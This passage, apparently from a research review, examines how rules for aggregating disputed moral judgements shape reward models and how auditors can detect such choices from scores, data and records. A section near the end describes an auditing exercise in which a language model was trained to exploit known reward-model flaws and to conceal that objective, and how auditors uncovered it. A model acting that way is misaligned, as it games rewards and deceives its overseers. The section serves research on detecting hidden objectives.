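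The results therefore depend heavily on GPT-4o mini's scores. Two human experts checked 50 of them and agreed 85% of the time on average. That is reassuring about obvious cases but gives little information about contested ones, where two experts are also a small sample of opinion. To measure faithfulness, the researchers could have held out some annotators and checked how often each trained model ranked new answers as those people did. They could have taken the scores for this ranking from the policy itself, as DPO allows.

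For these reasons, the study is good evidence that preparing the same ratings differently can change what a policy writes, but much weaker evidence that one method represents people better than another.

### Classifiers and reward models trained on disputed labels

Classifiers assign labels instead of writing answers, so studies of them can compare predictions with people's judgements more directly. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators had marked each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers trained one version of BERT on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate output layer for each of 106 annotators. For the third version, they averaged the predictions from these layers.

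| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive posts | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The last row covers posts that every annotator labelled either hateful or offensive, but without all choosing the same label. These made up 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set. Careless reading doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their label, and for 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words.

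The accuracy figures don't establish Muhumuza and colleagues' conclusion that better training can't recover what majority voting discards and that developers should change how they collect labels. The researchers apparently counted a prediction as correct if it matched the majority label. When two annotators choose "hateful" and one chooses "offensive", "hateful" is the majority label and also has the largest share of the soft label. A model that learned either label perfectly would make the same prediction, so we should expect equal accuracy. The annotators match the majority only two times out of three on such a post, which makes 58% accuracy less alarming.

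As expected, the model trained on soft labels was less confident in its mistakes. The model that represented annotators separately was less confident still, though averaging 106 conflicting predictions lowers confidence almost automatically. The researchers trained one model of each kind, so their significance tests cover variation between posts but not between random seeds. They present the extension to reward models as a hypothesis to test.

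*Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared reward models trained on every annotator's judgement with models trained on aggregated labels, using general preferences about answers. Both kinds produced score gaps on disputed pairs that resembled those on pairs with high agreement, although in theory a model trained on every judgement should give nearly equal scores to two answers that split people evenly. One possible reason is that the same comparison rarely appears twice, so the model has to predict disagreement from the text alone. A few dissenting judgements spread over thousands of different questions may not be enough for it to learn this. If so, much of the disagreement preserved in the dataset by keeping every judgement is lost in the reward model.

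*Scruples* (2020) is older, but it is the closest controlled comparison for explicitly moral judgements. It contains 32,000 real-life anecdotes with a community's verdicts on who was in the wrong, along with a set of short dilemmas. The researchers trained classifiers on majority labels, on soft labels, and on every verdict as a separate example, then measured how well the predicted shares of verdicts matched the real ones. Soft labels beat majority labels on both datasets. Training on every verdict worked as well as soft labels on the dilemmas, which all had the same number of verdicts, but did poorly on the anecdotes, where some had thousands more verdicts than others. This confirms on real data that popular items can dominate the loss when each judgement counts once. The advantage of soft labels over majority labels is less surprising, because the test scored predicted shares and majority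 labels discard that information.

No published experiment appears to have varied only the aggregation rule in a reward model trained on explicitly moral judgements, let alone measured the effect on a policy. Ren and colleagues worked with moral labels for tweets, but they changed the structure of the model as well as the labels. In jury learning, practitioners' juries changed 14% of classifications, but the method altered whose judgements counted as well as how they were combined. Nobody has measured how often Borda and Copeland rankings would differ on real moral questions, or how often the sum and the minimum would give different results.

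### Values inherited from the base model

Two reward models may also differ for reasons unrelated to their annotators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, including ArmoRM, the model with 19 separate scores. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had compared two reward models that a single developer trained on the same preference data, one from each base model. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

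To see whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They had each reward model score words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One dictionary separates agency, which covers individual goals (success, skills), from communion, which covers relationships (love, friends). On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing.

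The group averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If rankings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen ranking from the group with the higher average is higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time. The groups therefore overlap a good deal, but the difference is visible among the highest-scoring words, where it matters most for a policy trained to earn high scores. On average, the top ten words for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

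The second dictionary lists words for five moral values. When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness more than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity more. For the worst thing, only care showed the expected reversal, while authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same pattern. The scores for these three values may partly reflect how readily a model rewards certain words, whatever the question is.

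The difference was already present before anyone trained the reward models. Gemma and Llama gave different probabilities to the same words, both before and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues used the mathematics behind DPO to work out which reward would turn one model into the other. Up to a constant, this reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a word. They multiplied it by the word's average probability so that words neither model would use didn't distort the results. Going from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes, and the gap mostly grew with size.

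A controlled experiment then tested whether preference training removes the difference. The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the Bradley–Terry loss, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between agency and communion narrowed during the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. When they varied the size of a different dataset, the gap became small only at around 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and it still differed from both of the others at that size. Another team's reward models kept a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though they were trained with a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

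Christian and colleagues fixed the random seeds, so the runs are reproducible but don't show how much the gap would vary with other seeds. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, since the same pattern appeared in ten independently published models and with two datasets. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the evidence concerns one-word answers. A reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" might still rank two pieces of advice about an unfaithful husband exactly as its annotators would, because full answers give it much more information.

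The base model is still a serious alternative explanation for differences between reward models trained with different aggregation rules. Someone comparing a Llama-based reward model trained on majority labels with a Gemma-based one trained on soft labels could easily attribute a difference to the labels when it came from pretraining. The risk is greatest with small datasets, and datasets of moral judgements are often small. Ali and colleagues had 5,475 ratings for toxicity, far fewer than the 100,000 comparisons it took to bring Llama and Gemma close together.

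The base model can also influence the policy in two ways. It shapes the reward model's scores, and if the policy starts from the same base model, the drift penalty keeps the policy close to that model's original answers. A developer should therefore run the sensitivity test for every rule on at least two base models. If majority labels reverse the same contested pairs on both, the labels are probably responsible. If they reverse different pairs on each, the effect depends on the base model, and a result from Llama is a poor guide to what the same rule would do to Gemma.

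## Auditing a reward model from its scores alone

Developers can run the sensitivity test because they have the judgements and the ability to retrain the model, but outside auditors usually have neither. In a black-box audit, they can only submit questions and answers and read the scores, and few companies allow even that. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, wrote that no major laboratory had openly released a reward model, so outside audits mostly examine open models from smaller developers and research groups.

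### Three claims an auditor might make

Suppose an auditor notices that a reward model gives low scores to answers that recommend a kind lie. The auditor could claim that the model leans towards strict honesty, that this lean comes from how the developer weighted people's judgements, or that the developer used a particular aggregation rule. Each claim needs more information than the one above it in the table:

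| Claim | What the auditor needs |
| --- | --- |
| The model leans towards a moral view | Scores, and a standard to compare them with |
| The lean comes from the weighting | Also the judgements of each group on the same answers, and evidence against other causes |
| The developer used this rule and not another | Also answers on which the rules predict different scores, and knowledge of the score scale |

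*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models were poorly aligned with several demographic groups and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. This is evidence that the models lean towards other groups' views. The developers might have recruited few people from the poorly aligned groups, given their judgements little weight, or started from base models that already had this lean.

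### Recovering a group's weight

A mother thinks somebody is bullying her teenage son and asks a chatbot whether she should read his messages. Answer A says yes, and answer B tells her to talk to him first. An auditor suspects that the developer gave parents extra influence, so she runs a survey and finds that 80% of parents and 40% of non-parents prefer A. The reward model scores A 0.405 points above B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference implies that 60% of people prefer A.

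If the model has learned a weighted average of the two groups' judgements, and w is the parents' share of the total weight, then

0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.6

w = (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5

The parents therefore had half the influence. But if the survey had found rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the same scores would have implied a weight of (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.75. Without independent data on the groups, a model that implies 60% is compatible with any weight.

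Small errors also grow in this calculation, because the auditor divides by the gap between the groups. An error of 0.04 in the model's rate becomes an error of 0.1 in the weight when the gap is 0.4, and an error of 0.4 when the gap is 0.1. If she surveys 100 people in each group, chance alone adds a 95% margin of about 0.15 on either side of the estimate, so the true weight could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. She can narrow this range by asking about many pairs of answers, preferably ones that divide the groups sharply. More pairs won't correct the error that arises if the parents she surveys differ from those who worked as annotators.

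Even an exact answer would not show whether parents' influence came from recruitment or from annotator weights. Parents have half the influence if they made half the comparisons and every comparison counted once, or if they made a fifth of the comparisons and the developer counted each of theirs four times. Parents also tend to be older than other people, so what looks like extra weight for parents could be extra weight for older annotators.

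### What spoils the calculation

The logistic formula gives the right percentage only if the scores are on the scale that Bradley–Terry training produces. Doubling all the scores makes the gap between A and B 0.81, which implies a share of 69% and a parents' weight of 0.73. Halving them gives a parents' weight of 0.38.

Real scales differ far more than this. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) compared scores for sentences that differed only in the pronoun used for a person in a given occupation. The average gap per occupation was 27 points in a model called Eurus and 0.002 in ArmoRM. They attribute this difference to the models' scales, not to a difference in bias. In the mother's case, a gap of 27 would imply that everybody prefers A and give the parents an impossible weight of 1.5. A gap of 0.002 would give them a weight of 0.25.

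An auditor can estimate the scale from answers on which the groups agree. If 90% of parents and 90% of other people prefer one answer to another, the scores should imply 90% whatever the weights are, which requires a score gap of 2.2. A gap of 4.4 suggests that the scores are stretched by a factor of two. Dividing the scores by two corrects this if the stretch is the same for every question.

Rescaling doesn't remove a bias that comes from the base model. Suppose pretraining has added 0.4 to the gap in favour of answer A. The auditor would then estimate the parents' weight at 0.73, as when the scores were doubled, although nobody favoured parents. Christian and colleagues found that differences between base models can persist even when the preference data and training are identical, so an auditor could realistically make this mistake. Comparing the model with another built on the same base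 but trained on different judgements would help, if the auditor could find one.

The calculation also assumes that the model can reproduce the pooled share for every pair of answers, which a single score per answer often can't do. In the case of the unfaithful husband, 45% of annotators preferred B to A, but the fitted scores implied 63%. An auditor who knew that both camps were unanimous would infer a weight of 0.63 for the smaller one, although every annotator counted equally. Restricted features cause similar errors. If a reward model barely distinguishes reading a son's messages from reading a husband's, its score for answer A will partly reflect what people think about spying on husbands.

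Identifying the rule is harder still. Suppose the developer gave both groups equal influence but used the majority label from panels of three. The panels would favour A 65% of the time, and an auditor who assumed raw labels would calculate a weight of 0.62 for parents. A second pair of answers might expose the mistake. Here are the shares that different choices would produce if 90% of parents and 70% of other people prefer the first answer in that pair:

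| What the developer did | Implied share, mother's case | Implied share, second pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw labels, parents' weight 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Raw labels, parents' weight 0.62 | 65% | 82% |
| Majority of three, parents' weight 0.5 | 65% | 90% |
| Raw labels, parents' weight 0.5, scores multiplied by 1.5 | 65% | 89% |

The second pair separates majority labels from extra weight for parents, but it hardly separates majority labels from stretched scores. Telling 90% from 89% would take very accurate surveys and a model that fits almost perfectly. An auditor also can't tell from scores which welfare function a developer intended, because populations with quite different benefits can produce the same comparisons.

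### Searching for what a model rewards

Before calculating any weights, an auditor has to find out which answers a model tends to favour. The most exhaustive search covers only answers one token long. Christian, Kirk and colleagues used ten highly ranked open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment that the model handles as one unit, and there are about 128,000 of them in Llama 3 and 256,000 in Gemma.

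The study that found the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" also found more troubling results at the bottom of the rankings. The Gemma-based model of that pair gave its lowest scores mostly to words for violence, slurs and Hitler, while the Llama-based one gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minorities. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" −11.3, when its scores ranged from −11.4 to 3.4.

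Christian and colleagues think such scores probably arise because these words appear so often in harmful answers that annotators rejected. If so, the model learned to penalise the word from annotators who were objecting to abuse. An auditor who sees only the score therefore can't tell whether the developer gave gay annotators too little weight. If gay annotators rejected abusive answers more consistently than others did, giving them more weight could have pushed the word's score even lower. Single-token scores can show that a model leans against a word but not why, and a model that scores a word badly may still judge a full paragraph sensibly.

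Longer answers are too numerous to score exhaustively, so Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models do the searching:

1. A language model reads sample answers with their scores and suggests attributes that might raise the score, such as "ends with a friendly phrase".
2. Another model rewrites answers so that each exists with and without the attribute, changing as little else as possible.
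3. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, says which is better.
4. The search keeps attributes that the reward model scores highly and the judge dislikes, creates variations of them and repeats the process.

The researchers ran this search on Skywork-V2-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, using questions on 20 topics. It produced 17 candidates, and 10 of them held up on new questions for both the reward model and the judge. One of the strangest began as a suggestion about spelling errors and evolved into "triple spaces between words", which raised the scores of answers about politics. A more serious one concerned questions about events that never happened. In a follow-up, adding specific false details to answers raised the score by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

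Comparing the scores of two versions of an answer that differ in one attribute gives good evidence that the attribute itself changes the score, but it doesn't show how the model came to reward it. If the attribute is confident detail, for example, annotators may have been fooled by it, or the developer may have given too much weight to the annotators who were.

The method also relies on the judge to define a bias. Wang and colleagues argue that the choice of judge matters little because the biases they found are clearly undesirable, which is reasonable for a bias such as triple spaces. But if a reward model gives a higher score to telling the father with dementia the truth and Claude rates sparing him higher, the disagreement doesn't show that the reward model is wrong. For moral questions, an auditor could replace the judge with panels from two groups and search for attributes that one group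 likes and the other dislikes. Those attributes would provide the large gaps that the weight calculation needs.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, tries to describe a reward model's overall behaviour by finding written criteria that would lead a language model to make the same choices. One model writes many sets of criteria, and a second model uses each set to compare pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first model for criteria whose comparisons come closest to the reward model's predicted preferences.

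They applied this to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT users and one on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The criteria for the general users' model included giving concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" occurred and accepting the user's premise. The criteria for the experts' model put more emphasis on accuracy, following instructions exactly and keeping refusals short. For the general users' model, the criteria reproduced about 76% of its choices on new pairs.

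Each reward model gives all the weight to one population, but the two populations also judged different questions and answers. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria reflect both differences, so this is only partly an audit of whose judgements count. Having both populations judge the same pairs would separate the two effects. If one reward model were trained on a mixture of the two populations' judgements, the search would return a single set of criteria, which would not show how much each population had contributed.

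An auditor also cannot infer criterion weights from the results. Midway through the search on the experts' model, the criteria came with percentages, including 30% for doing the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for safety. Later versions dropped most of the percentages, left the judge to weigh the criteria, and agreed with the reward model more often. An auditor who had stopped earlier might have reported that safety made up 5% of the score. Very different sets of criteria can match most of the same choices, especially when a quarter of the choices remain unexplained.

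### Checking that a lean isn't an artefact of the test

A score may depend on details that have nothing to do with morality. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. They altered the pairs in ten ways, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link to the question, or by translating the answers. For each pair, they calculated how much the alteration lowered the model's confidence in the better answer:

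change = σ(r(better) − r(worse)) before − σ(r(better) − r(worse)) after

The researchers calculated the effect size by dividing the average change by its standard deviation, and used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain it. If an alteration has no systematic effect, confidence is as likely to rise as to fall, so they flipped the signs of the changes at random many times and counted how often the result was at least as extreme as the observed one. Because they ran ten tests per model, they also adjusted the significance thresholds to limit the share of false alarms.

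On everyday chat questions, more than four fifths of the models lost confidence significantly under at least one alteration. ArmoRM withstood all five changes to the question, but replacing words in the answers with synonyms had an effect size of 0.35, and translating the answers had one of 0.50. The researchers also trained policies on ten of the reward models, using altered inputs. The more vulnerable a reward model was, the worse its policy did compared with one trained on clean inputs (rank correlation −0.88). However, they had picked five models with low vulnerability and five with high, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be across all 26.

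An auditor could use the same test to judge how far to trust a recovered weight. If adding a web link to the mother's question moves the implied share from 60% to 64%, the parents' weight moves from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the link has nothing to do with parents. A lean probably doesn't come from weighting if it disappears when the auditor rewords the question. Even if it remains, the auditor can't tell from this test whether it comes from the weights, the choice of annotators or pretraining.

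The wording of a test can create an apparent moral lean. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's paper, first titled *Misaligned by Reward*, turned existing moral datasets into pairs of answers and examined five reward models in detail. Each Moral Stories pair describes a decent and an indecent way to get something done. For instance, a man who can't find his toothbrush either buys a new one or secretly uses his partner's. The five models scored the decent course higher in 88% to 95% of cases. On the ETHICS questions about duties, justice and character, they were correct in 84% to 98% of cases in the standard test set. On the questions about well-being, they were correct in only 42% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%.

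An auditor could easily have mistaken the effect of the test's wording for evidence that these models attach almost no weight to well-being. The test asked, "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?" and then scored a description of a situation as if it were the reply. When the researchers instead asked for a description of a pleasant situation, accuracy rose to between 69% and 79%. Rewording made an even larger difference on short questions about everyday morality, where the largest of the five models went from 39% to 99.6% on matched pairs. Accuracy on long stories from Reddit stayed close to chance with either wording, so wording does not explain all of the low scores.

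An auditor can learn almost nothing about a reward model's weights from high accuracy on datasets such as ETHICS, which excludes examples on which people disagreed. On the examples that remain, nearly any weighting would produce the same verdicts. If 98% of one group and 96% of another think an action is wrong, the gap is 0.02, so an error of 0.04 in the model's rate changes the calculated weight by 0.04/0.02, or 2. An audit of the weights therefore needs contested cases.

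An average can also hide opposite biases that cancel out. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested a different kind of judgement, how the models scored stereotypes. The Skywork model looked neutral overall, scoring the stereotype higher in about 51% of all pairs, but the figure was 64% for pairs about gender and 43% for those about race. Across 24 models, those with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but this link vanished when the researchers compared only models from the same base-model family. That again points to the base model, although models from one family often share training data too.

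Some score differences are too small to interpret. When the researchers rescored the same sentences and changed only the batch size, between 2% and 20% of the rankings in their pronoun test reversed.

### When matching verdicts rest on different reasons

A developer who weights separate moral criteria can't tell from a trained model's verdicts alone whether it respects those weights. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new verdicts, with reasons, on 500 items from ETHICS. Three human annotators and seven language models judged each item. The three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the annotators' majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as two annotators matched each other.

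Their reasons differed more. In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and gets the reply, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties, people most often chose "irrelevant", at 38%, whereas the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The moral principle people named most often in these items was keeping promises, which the models named much less.

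People also disagreed with one another about reasons. For the items about duties, the principles that two annotators chose overlapped by only 0.27 on a scale where 1 means identical choices, compared with 0.24 for an annotator and a model. The overall pattern of reasons is therefore stronger evidence that models differ from people than individual items are. The five annotators were broadly Central European, so other people might show a different pattern.

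The study tested language models that can state reasons, whereas a reward model returns only a number. Machidon and colleagues caution that even stated reasons may not be what caused a verdict. An auditor would have to infer a reward model's criteria from its scores on cases where those criteria favour different answers. Suppose one model gives keeping promises a weight of 0.8 and avoiding harm 0.2, and another has these weights reversed. If a man wants to watch television instead of giving a sick neighbour a promised lift, both models will score "keep your promise" higher. They may differ if he wants to cancel a promised lunch to drive the neighbour to hospital. If a reward model scores keeping the lunch higher, the developer may have given promises a high weight, but a separate harm score that failed to register the neighbour's illness would produce the same answer.

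## Auditing with training data, model internals and records

The developer's files might show whether a surprising score comes from a high weight on promises or from a faulty harm score. Researchers disagree about what to call access to such files.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as full access to the system, including its internal settings and the ability to train it further. Training data, source code and documentation fall into a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access includes the source code but typically not the training data, and in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) it includes both. An auditor with a promise of "white-box access" may therefore receive the model and none of the judgements behind it. It is safer to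 ask for each kind of material by name:

| Material | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw labels with a code for each annotator | How people split on each item, and how much each person contributed | What the developer did with the labels |
| Combined labels | The verdicts that went into training | How people split, and who they were |
| Training code | The loss, the filters and any annotator weights in the loss | Whether the released model came from this version of the code |
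| The model's internal settings | Separate criterion scores, if the model has them, and the effect of training, if earlier versions survive | Whose judgements produced the scores |
| Decision records | Which alternatives the developer considered, and why it rejected them | Whether the account is accurate |

An outside regulator typically starts with black-box access and depends on the model's owner for everything in this table, according to *AI Forensics*.

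### Reading the rule from a disputed item

Suppose five annotators judge the case of the mother who wonders whether to read her son's messages. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 prefer answer A (read them), and annotators 4 and 5 prefer answer B (talk to him first). An auditor who has these raw labels can look up the same item in the combined data:

| Entry in the combined data | Rule it points to |
| --- | --- |
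| "A is better" | Majority label |
| 0.6 for A | Soft label with equal weights |
| 0.43 for A | Soft label with extra weight for annotators 4 and 5, since 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.43 |
| No entry | A filter that drops split items |

A single item can leave some doubt, because the developer would also get "A is better" 60% of the time by picking one annotator at random. If ten items with a 3 to 2 split all carry the majority's choice, random picking becomes an implausible explanation, since it would produce this result only 0.6% of the time. Similarly, an entry of 0.43 shows that annotators 4 and 5 together count for four people, but not whether each counts double or one of them counts three times. Items that they judged separately would settle this.

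If the developer deletes the raw labels and keeps only "A is better", the auditor can't recover the rule, because the same entry could come from a unanimous panel, a 3-to-2 majority for A, or a minority of two whose votes had extra weight. A soft label of 0.6 preserves more information, but it doesn't show whether three out of five people chose A or 60 out of 100.

Raw labels aren't always enough either. When a developer puts every comparison into the loss separately, the loss combines them and no combined label exists. The auditor then needs the training code, which would contain any instruction to count each parent's comparisons four times. With both the data and the code, the auditor can also retrain the model under a different rule and run the sensitivity test.

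### Measuring what a model learned from its data

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a public Anthropic dataset and two versions of a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The dataset contains 160,800 pairs of answers chosen for helpfulness and harmlessness, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. OpenAssistant trained the earlier version of the model without this dataset and the later version with it.

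The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo mark every answer for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the target features, which the training aimed to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were "spoiler" features, which a model might learn to reward by accident. The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

score = baseline for the question + sum over all features of b × (1 if the answer has the feature, 0 if not)

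The number b, called the feature's imprint, is how many points the feature adds to the score when everything else is equal. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Other things being equal, the later model would therefore score a harmless, plain answer 1.28 points above a harmful, eloquent one, whereas the earlier model would have scored it 2.25 points below. Both models' scores span about 14 points, so a change of scale doesn't explain the difference.

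Having both versions helps auditors separate the effect of the judgements from that of the base model, which they can rarely do with only black-box access. Both reward models started from the same base model, so the change in imprint probably comes from the additional training. But an imprint isn't a criterion weight that somebody chose, and it also depends on what GPT-4 Turbo labels as harmless. Revel and colleagues report that some labels may change when a different language model assigns them.

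The study also measured alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. It fell from 43% to 26% with the additional training, although on 8% of all pairs the earlier model matched the human choice and the later one did not. The resistance may partly be due to many pairs being hard to judge. In 73% of them, GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in the target features. Where it found one, it agreed with the human choice 86% of the time if both reward models had matched that choice, but only 34% of the time if neither had.

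SEAL suggests noisy labels and an inaccurate reward model as possible reasons. Moral disagreement could produce the same figures. Suppose 74% of people prefer the first answer in every pair, and each label comes from one person chosen at random. A reward model that always sided with the majority would match 74% of the labels and show 26% resistance, even though it was always right about what most people prefer. Several judgements of each pair, with annotator codes, would distinguish these explanations. SEAL used only the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, so it can't identify an aggregation rule.

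As a third measure, the researchers tested how easily the results change. They had a small language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. When the new wording made the preferred answer's tone less positive, the odds of a new mismatch rose by 13%.

### Checking whether scores measure what their names say

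Anyone can download ArmoRM and read its 19 scores, along with the weight each gets for a given prompt. *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the model's official page by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, includes code that checks whether the weighted scores add up to the final one. It also compares the model's predicted ratings of one answer with the actual ratings: 2.8 against 3 for helpfulness, 2.9 against 3 for correctness, 3.5 against 4 for coherence, 1.4 against 2 for complexity and 1.3 against 2 for verbosity.

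ArmoRM's published training details also help with the problem of scale. To set the criterion weights, Wang and colleagues multiplied the final score by an adjustable factor before applying the Bradley–Terry loss. The factor started at 100 and is not included in the final score the model outputs. If it stayed near 100, a gap of 0.002 between two scores corresponds to 0.2 in the loss, which implies that 55% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer. In the mother's case, the parents' estimated weight would then be 0.37 instead of 0.25.

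A criterion score may not measure what its name suggests. An informal forum post reports a test that counted how often each of ArmoRM's 19 scores was higher for the answer people preferred, with 65% as the minimum for a valid score. On 800 pairs from the dataset used in SEAL, only a readability score passed. The helpfulness score was higher for the preferred answer in 43% of pairs, and the safety score in 52%. On RewardBench, whose pairs test specific abilities, 17 of the 19 scores passed, and the safety score reached 85%.

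The author concluded that the test data caused most of the failures. The author also ran a test on HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate human ratings for five qualities, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one quality. The verbosity score was higher for the more verbose answer 95% of the time. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness score was higher for the more helpful answer 67% of the time, and the safety score was higher for that answer 71% of the time. If the two scores overlap this much, a developer who raises the weight on safety may also be rewarding helpfulness.

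These results need caution because a verbosity score could measure length perfectly and still pick the preferred answer less than half the time, if people like shorter answers. Some of the post's labels are also doubtful. Engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness don't appear on ArmoRM's official list of scores, and the only readability score on that list is for code. The five scores that match HelpSteer2's ratings are the safest to interpret, although that test wasn't fully independent because ArmoRM learned them from the original HelpSteer dataset.

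### A test with a planted objective

In an exercise at Anthropic in 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, compared auditors with different kinds of access. They trained a language model to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, even where users wouldn't want it, and to conceal this. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model:

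| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Model and training data | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and training data | Found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, but without one tool for studying internals | Found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The successful teams all found a few documents in the training data that described supposed flaws in reward models. These made up only one in 10,000 documents in the main collection the teams received. Team 3 could have examined the model's internals but only queried it and searched the data, which suggests that the data was particularly valuable.

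Four teams are too few to measure the benefit of access precisely, especially since they differed in size and background. Marks and colleagues also believe the fourth team could in principle have succeeded with queries alone.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and released the trained model and its training data. Two query methods that had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts in the original study almost never worked on the new model. The researchers did find a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited the supposed flaws. They ran no new contest between teams, so the replication adds no evidence on whether this pattern or access to the training data helps auditors.

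Both studies concern a hidden objective in a language model, so they apply to aggregation rules only by analogy. In the original exercise, documents in the training data stated the crucial facts outright, whereas a label doesn't record that a majority chose it. But an aggregation rule should be easier to find in one way, because an auditor with both raw and combined labels can calculate it without searching millions of documents.

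### The record an auditor would need

Even complete data and code don't explain why a developer chose one rule over another, or which rules it tried first. A written record can. Here is an invented record for a dataset that includes the mother's question:

| Entry | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who judged | 200 parents and 800 other adults in Britain, 50 comparisons each | Compare the annotators with the population they stand for |
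| Instructions | "Which answer should the chatbot give?" | See whether people gave their own view or applied a policy |
| Items dropped | 1,500 of 10,000 pairs, all with splits of 3 to 2 | Check which moral questions disappeared |
| Annotator weights | 1 for everybody | Test whether other weights change the results |
| Combination method | Majority label from panels of five | Recalculate the labels |
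| Loss | Bradley–Terry, with a small penalty on large scores | Retrain the reward model |
| Criterion weights | 0.7 for overall preference and 0.3 for avoiding harm, after scaling both to the same spread | Work out when harm changes the ranking |
| Alternatives tried | Soft labels, which reversed 6% of contested pairs | See what the choice of rule changed, and ask why the developer made it |

Developers could easily leave out the last entry. Suppose a developer tries eight rules and keeps the one whose answers its staff like best. The staff's moral views decided the outcome, even though the chosen rule may look neutral. The record should say how the developer compared the alternatives, and ideally when it settled on a method for choosing between them.

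The documentation for ArmoRM covers several of these entries, including the loss and the criteria. But an auditor would also need the records of the dataset a judgement came from to find out who made it and what instructions they had.

An auditor shouldn't rely on the record alone. If she has the raw labels, she can recalculate a sample of the combined labels. She can also retrain the model with several random seeds and check whether the released model's scores fall within the range from these runs.

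### What the law requires and what companies disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Most must also keep technical documentation for regulators, covering the main design choices in training and how they obtained, selected and cleaned their data. A regulator could reasonably ask for the aggregation rule under these headings, but the Act doesn't specifically list annotator weights or combination methods. The public summary can omit them, as Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 does.

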